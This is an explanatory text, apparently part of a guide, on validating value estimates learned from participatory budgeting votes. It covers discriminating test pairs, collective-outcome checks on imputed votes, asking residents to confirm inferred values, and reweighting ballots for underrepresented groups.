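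A model can pass all these tests and still have the wrong values. Weights of 0.65 and 0.95 on sustainability both predict that a voter will prefer the park to the cameras, so a test full of similar pairs can't distinguish them. A choice between the park and the relabelled footpath (0.7, 0.9) can distinguish them, because a voter with a weight of 0.65 would prefer the footpath but a voter with a weight of 0.95 would not. The most useful votes to hide are those for which the remaining candidate weights predict different choices.

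Accurate predictions also don't show that the labels are right. If someone swapped the names "sustainability" and "safety" throughout the city's files, the predictions would stay the same, but the conclusions about how much residents value each would be reversed. The circularity of constructed labels is a milder version of this problem.

People's choices may also depend on things other than values. Yao and colleagues studied an existing dataset of conversations in which people chose between chatbot answers, often on controversial subjects. A language model sorted the reasons people gave for their choices. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Even among the quarter of pairs whose answers differed most in values, only 10.4% of comments mentioned values. A model could predict many of these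 choices by learning what makes an answer helpful, so it would be a mistake to read its weights as moral priorities. Budget votes may similarly depend on whether a project has a clear title or a good photograph.

### Checking the collective result

Predictions of individual votes can be mostly right while the estimate of overall support is badly wrong. Suppose 1,000 people haven't voted on a statement, and a program estimates that each has a 60% chance of agreeing. The most likely vote for each person is "agree", so the program fills in 1,000 agreements. It gets 60% of the votes right and reports unanimous support. Averaging the probabilities would have given the correct figure of 60%.

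In September 2026 Lequeu and colleagues examined this kind of distortion in the votes that consultation platforms predict. In one of their examples, a program predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, but one statement's approval falls from 80% to 40%. Measures of fairness between groups can miss such errors. If one group supports a statement and another opposes it, a program that predicts 50% support in both erases their disagreement, but it appears to treat the groups alike because it is equally wrong about each.

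The researchers therefore scored several prediction methods on collective outcomes as well as individual votes, using the 14 consultations they had compiled. The methods ranged from copying the votes of similar participants to neural networks. The researchers also tested a language model on three of the consultations. The table shows the main collective measures.

| What should survive | How they measured it | Result |
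|---|---|---|
| Each statement's approval rate | Share of statements whose rate, after the program fills the gaps, stays within the 95% confidence interval from the real votes | No method reached 95% on any consultation |
| Each group's approval rate | Largest error for any group on a statement, averaged over statements | 21.7 percentage points for the best method |
| Groups of people who vote alike | Match between the groups before and after (100 is identical, 0 is chance) | 22.9 for the best method |

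Accuracy on single votes was almost unrelated to these outcomes. Differences in balanced accuracy explained between 5% and 14% of the variation in the three measures. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and statements, came fifth on the first and third measures and sixth on the second. Giving the programs more votes per participant improved balanced accuracy and reduced the errors in group approval, but it hardly changed the other two measures.

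The approval-rate test gives a method plenty of room for error. In the consultation on the future of Europe, the average statement has about 204 real votes, so with 80% approval the interval would run from roughly 74% to 85%. The figure for group approval is less reliable. Two of the three consultations that record participants' backgrounds have only about six votes per statement, so a single wrong prediction can change a small group's approval rate a lot.

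The result on groups is the most worrying one for a value learner. If a program fills in missing votes before someone looks for clusters of voters with different priorities, the clusters may have little to do with how people really voted. It is safer to estimate value systems from the real votes alone. The collective test also works on value systems. An analyst can use the estimated weights to predict how many votes each project should get, in the whole city and in each district, and compare the predictions with the actual count.

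### Asking the people concerned

The most direct way to check an estimate of someone's values is to ask them whether it fits. *AI and My Values* did this with 20 people whose values a language model had inferred from their chats. Overall, the model overstated how much they cared about self-direction and understated how much they cared about tradition. Errors like these don't cancel out, so a city that averaged such estimates would conclude that its residents were more independent-minded and less traditional than they are. However, the participants were all in their twenties and came from the researchers' own networks.

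People's approval of an estimate of their values is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. Thirteen of the 20 participants in *AI and My Values* ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, although 15 had preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire answers. At least eight people did both. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), by the same team, adds that the program's account changed how participants saw their own values. A resident who reads a fluent explanation of her priorities may come to agree with it, so a city should record her own answer before showing her the estimate.

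A control makes the test much more informative. The same team had a program answer dilemmas in each participant's voice, and participants rated the answers without knowing what each was based on. One version used their chats, another used their questionnaire, a third inverted their values, and a fourth was random. A city could likewise show each resident three estimates: her own, a neighbour's and a reversed copy of her own. If people accept the neighbour's as readily as their own, the estimates are so vague that they fit everyone.

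The estimate can also be compared with a survey of the same people. The survey should ask about the specific decision, such as how much parking a resident would give up for a park, rather than about values in general. General questionnaires barely predicted the priorities of Re3Culture's participants on specific questions, whereas people choosing between homes to rent could report quite accurately how much weight they gave each factor.

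A survey of the same area is easier to get but harder to interpret. If 40% of voters and 40% of survey respondents seem to put security first, the two groups may still be made up of different people. If the figures differ, the estimates may be wrong, the voters may be unlike the survey respondents, or the ballot may have lacked a security project worth funding.

### Finding and correcting for missing people

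Few residents vote in participatory budgeting, so even perfect estimates of every voter's values may describe the city badly. To measure how much it matters who is left out, Yao and colleagues removed people from each culture's full sample in different ways. Random subsets stayed closer to the full sample than subsets limited to one age group, gender, region or ethnic group. A small but broad sample can therefore represent a culture better than a large one drawn from a single group.

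The language models that Yao and colleagues used to simulate people generally matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. The models were also closer to what people thought their community expected than to what people personally wanted.

The obvious check is to calculate the results separately for each group and look at the worst one, as Lequeu and colleagues do with balanced accuracy. They exclude groups with fewer than 25 people to keep the statistics reliable, so the smallest groups are not checked.

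Reweighting ballots corrects for groups that are underrepresented among voters but not absent. How well it works depends on which characteristic the city weights by. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and 300 of them are parents of schoolchildren. All the parents are under 50, as are 200 of the other residents. If 30% of parents and 10% of everyone else vote, 90 of the 160 voters are parents, or 56%. Weighting by age reduces the parents' share of the vote to 41%, while weighting by whether voters are parents reduces it to 30%, their share of the population.

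| | Parents' share |
|---|---|
| Residents | 30% |
| Ballots as cast | 56% |
| Ballots reweighted by age | 41% |
| Ballots reweighted by parenthood | 30% |

Reweighting by age removes only part of the error, because parents are still over-represented among the voters under 50. Removing all of it requires reweighting by the characteristic that affected turnout, which a city often doesn't record.

Even the last row is right only if the parents who voted want the same things as the parents who didn't. Similarly, giving extra weight to the older people who voted online in Józsefváros would assume that they resemble the older people who voted on paper.

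Large weights also make the results unstable. Suppose a group makes up 20% of residents but cast only four of 200 ballots. Each of those four ballots counts ten times, so one person's vote for a flood wall adds 5 percentage points to its support. The 200 weighted ballots carry about as much information as 75 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Weighting cannot represent a group that cast no ballots.

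If the learner sorts people into clusters, reweighting has to happen before the clustering. A group with only four ballots is unlikely to form its own cluster, so the learner will assign its members to whichever larger cluster is most like them. Changing the sizes of the clusters afterwards would give more influence to priorities that the group may not share.

When a group is nearly absent from the data, the remedy is to ask its members directly. A city can invite a random sample of residents to fill in the same ballot and compare their answers with the volunteers' answers, as researchers did in Súdwest-Fryslân.
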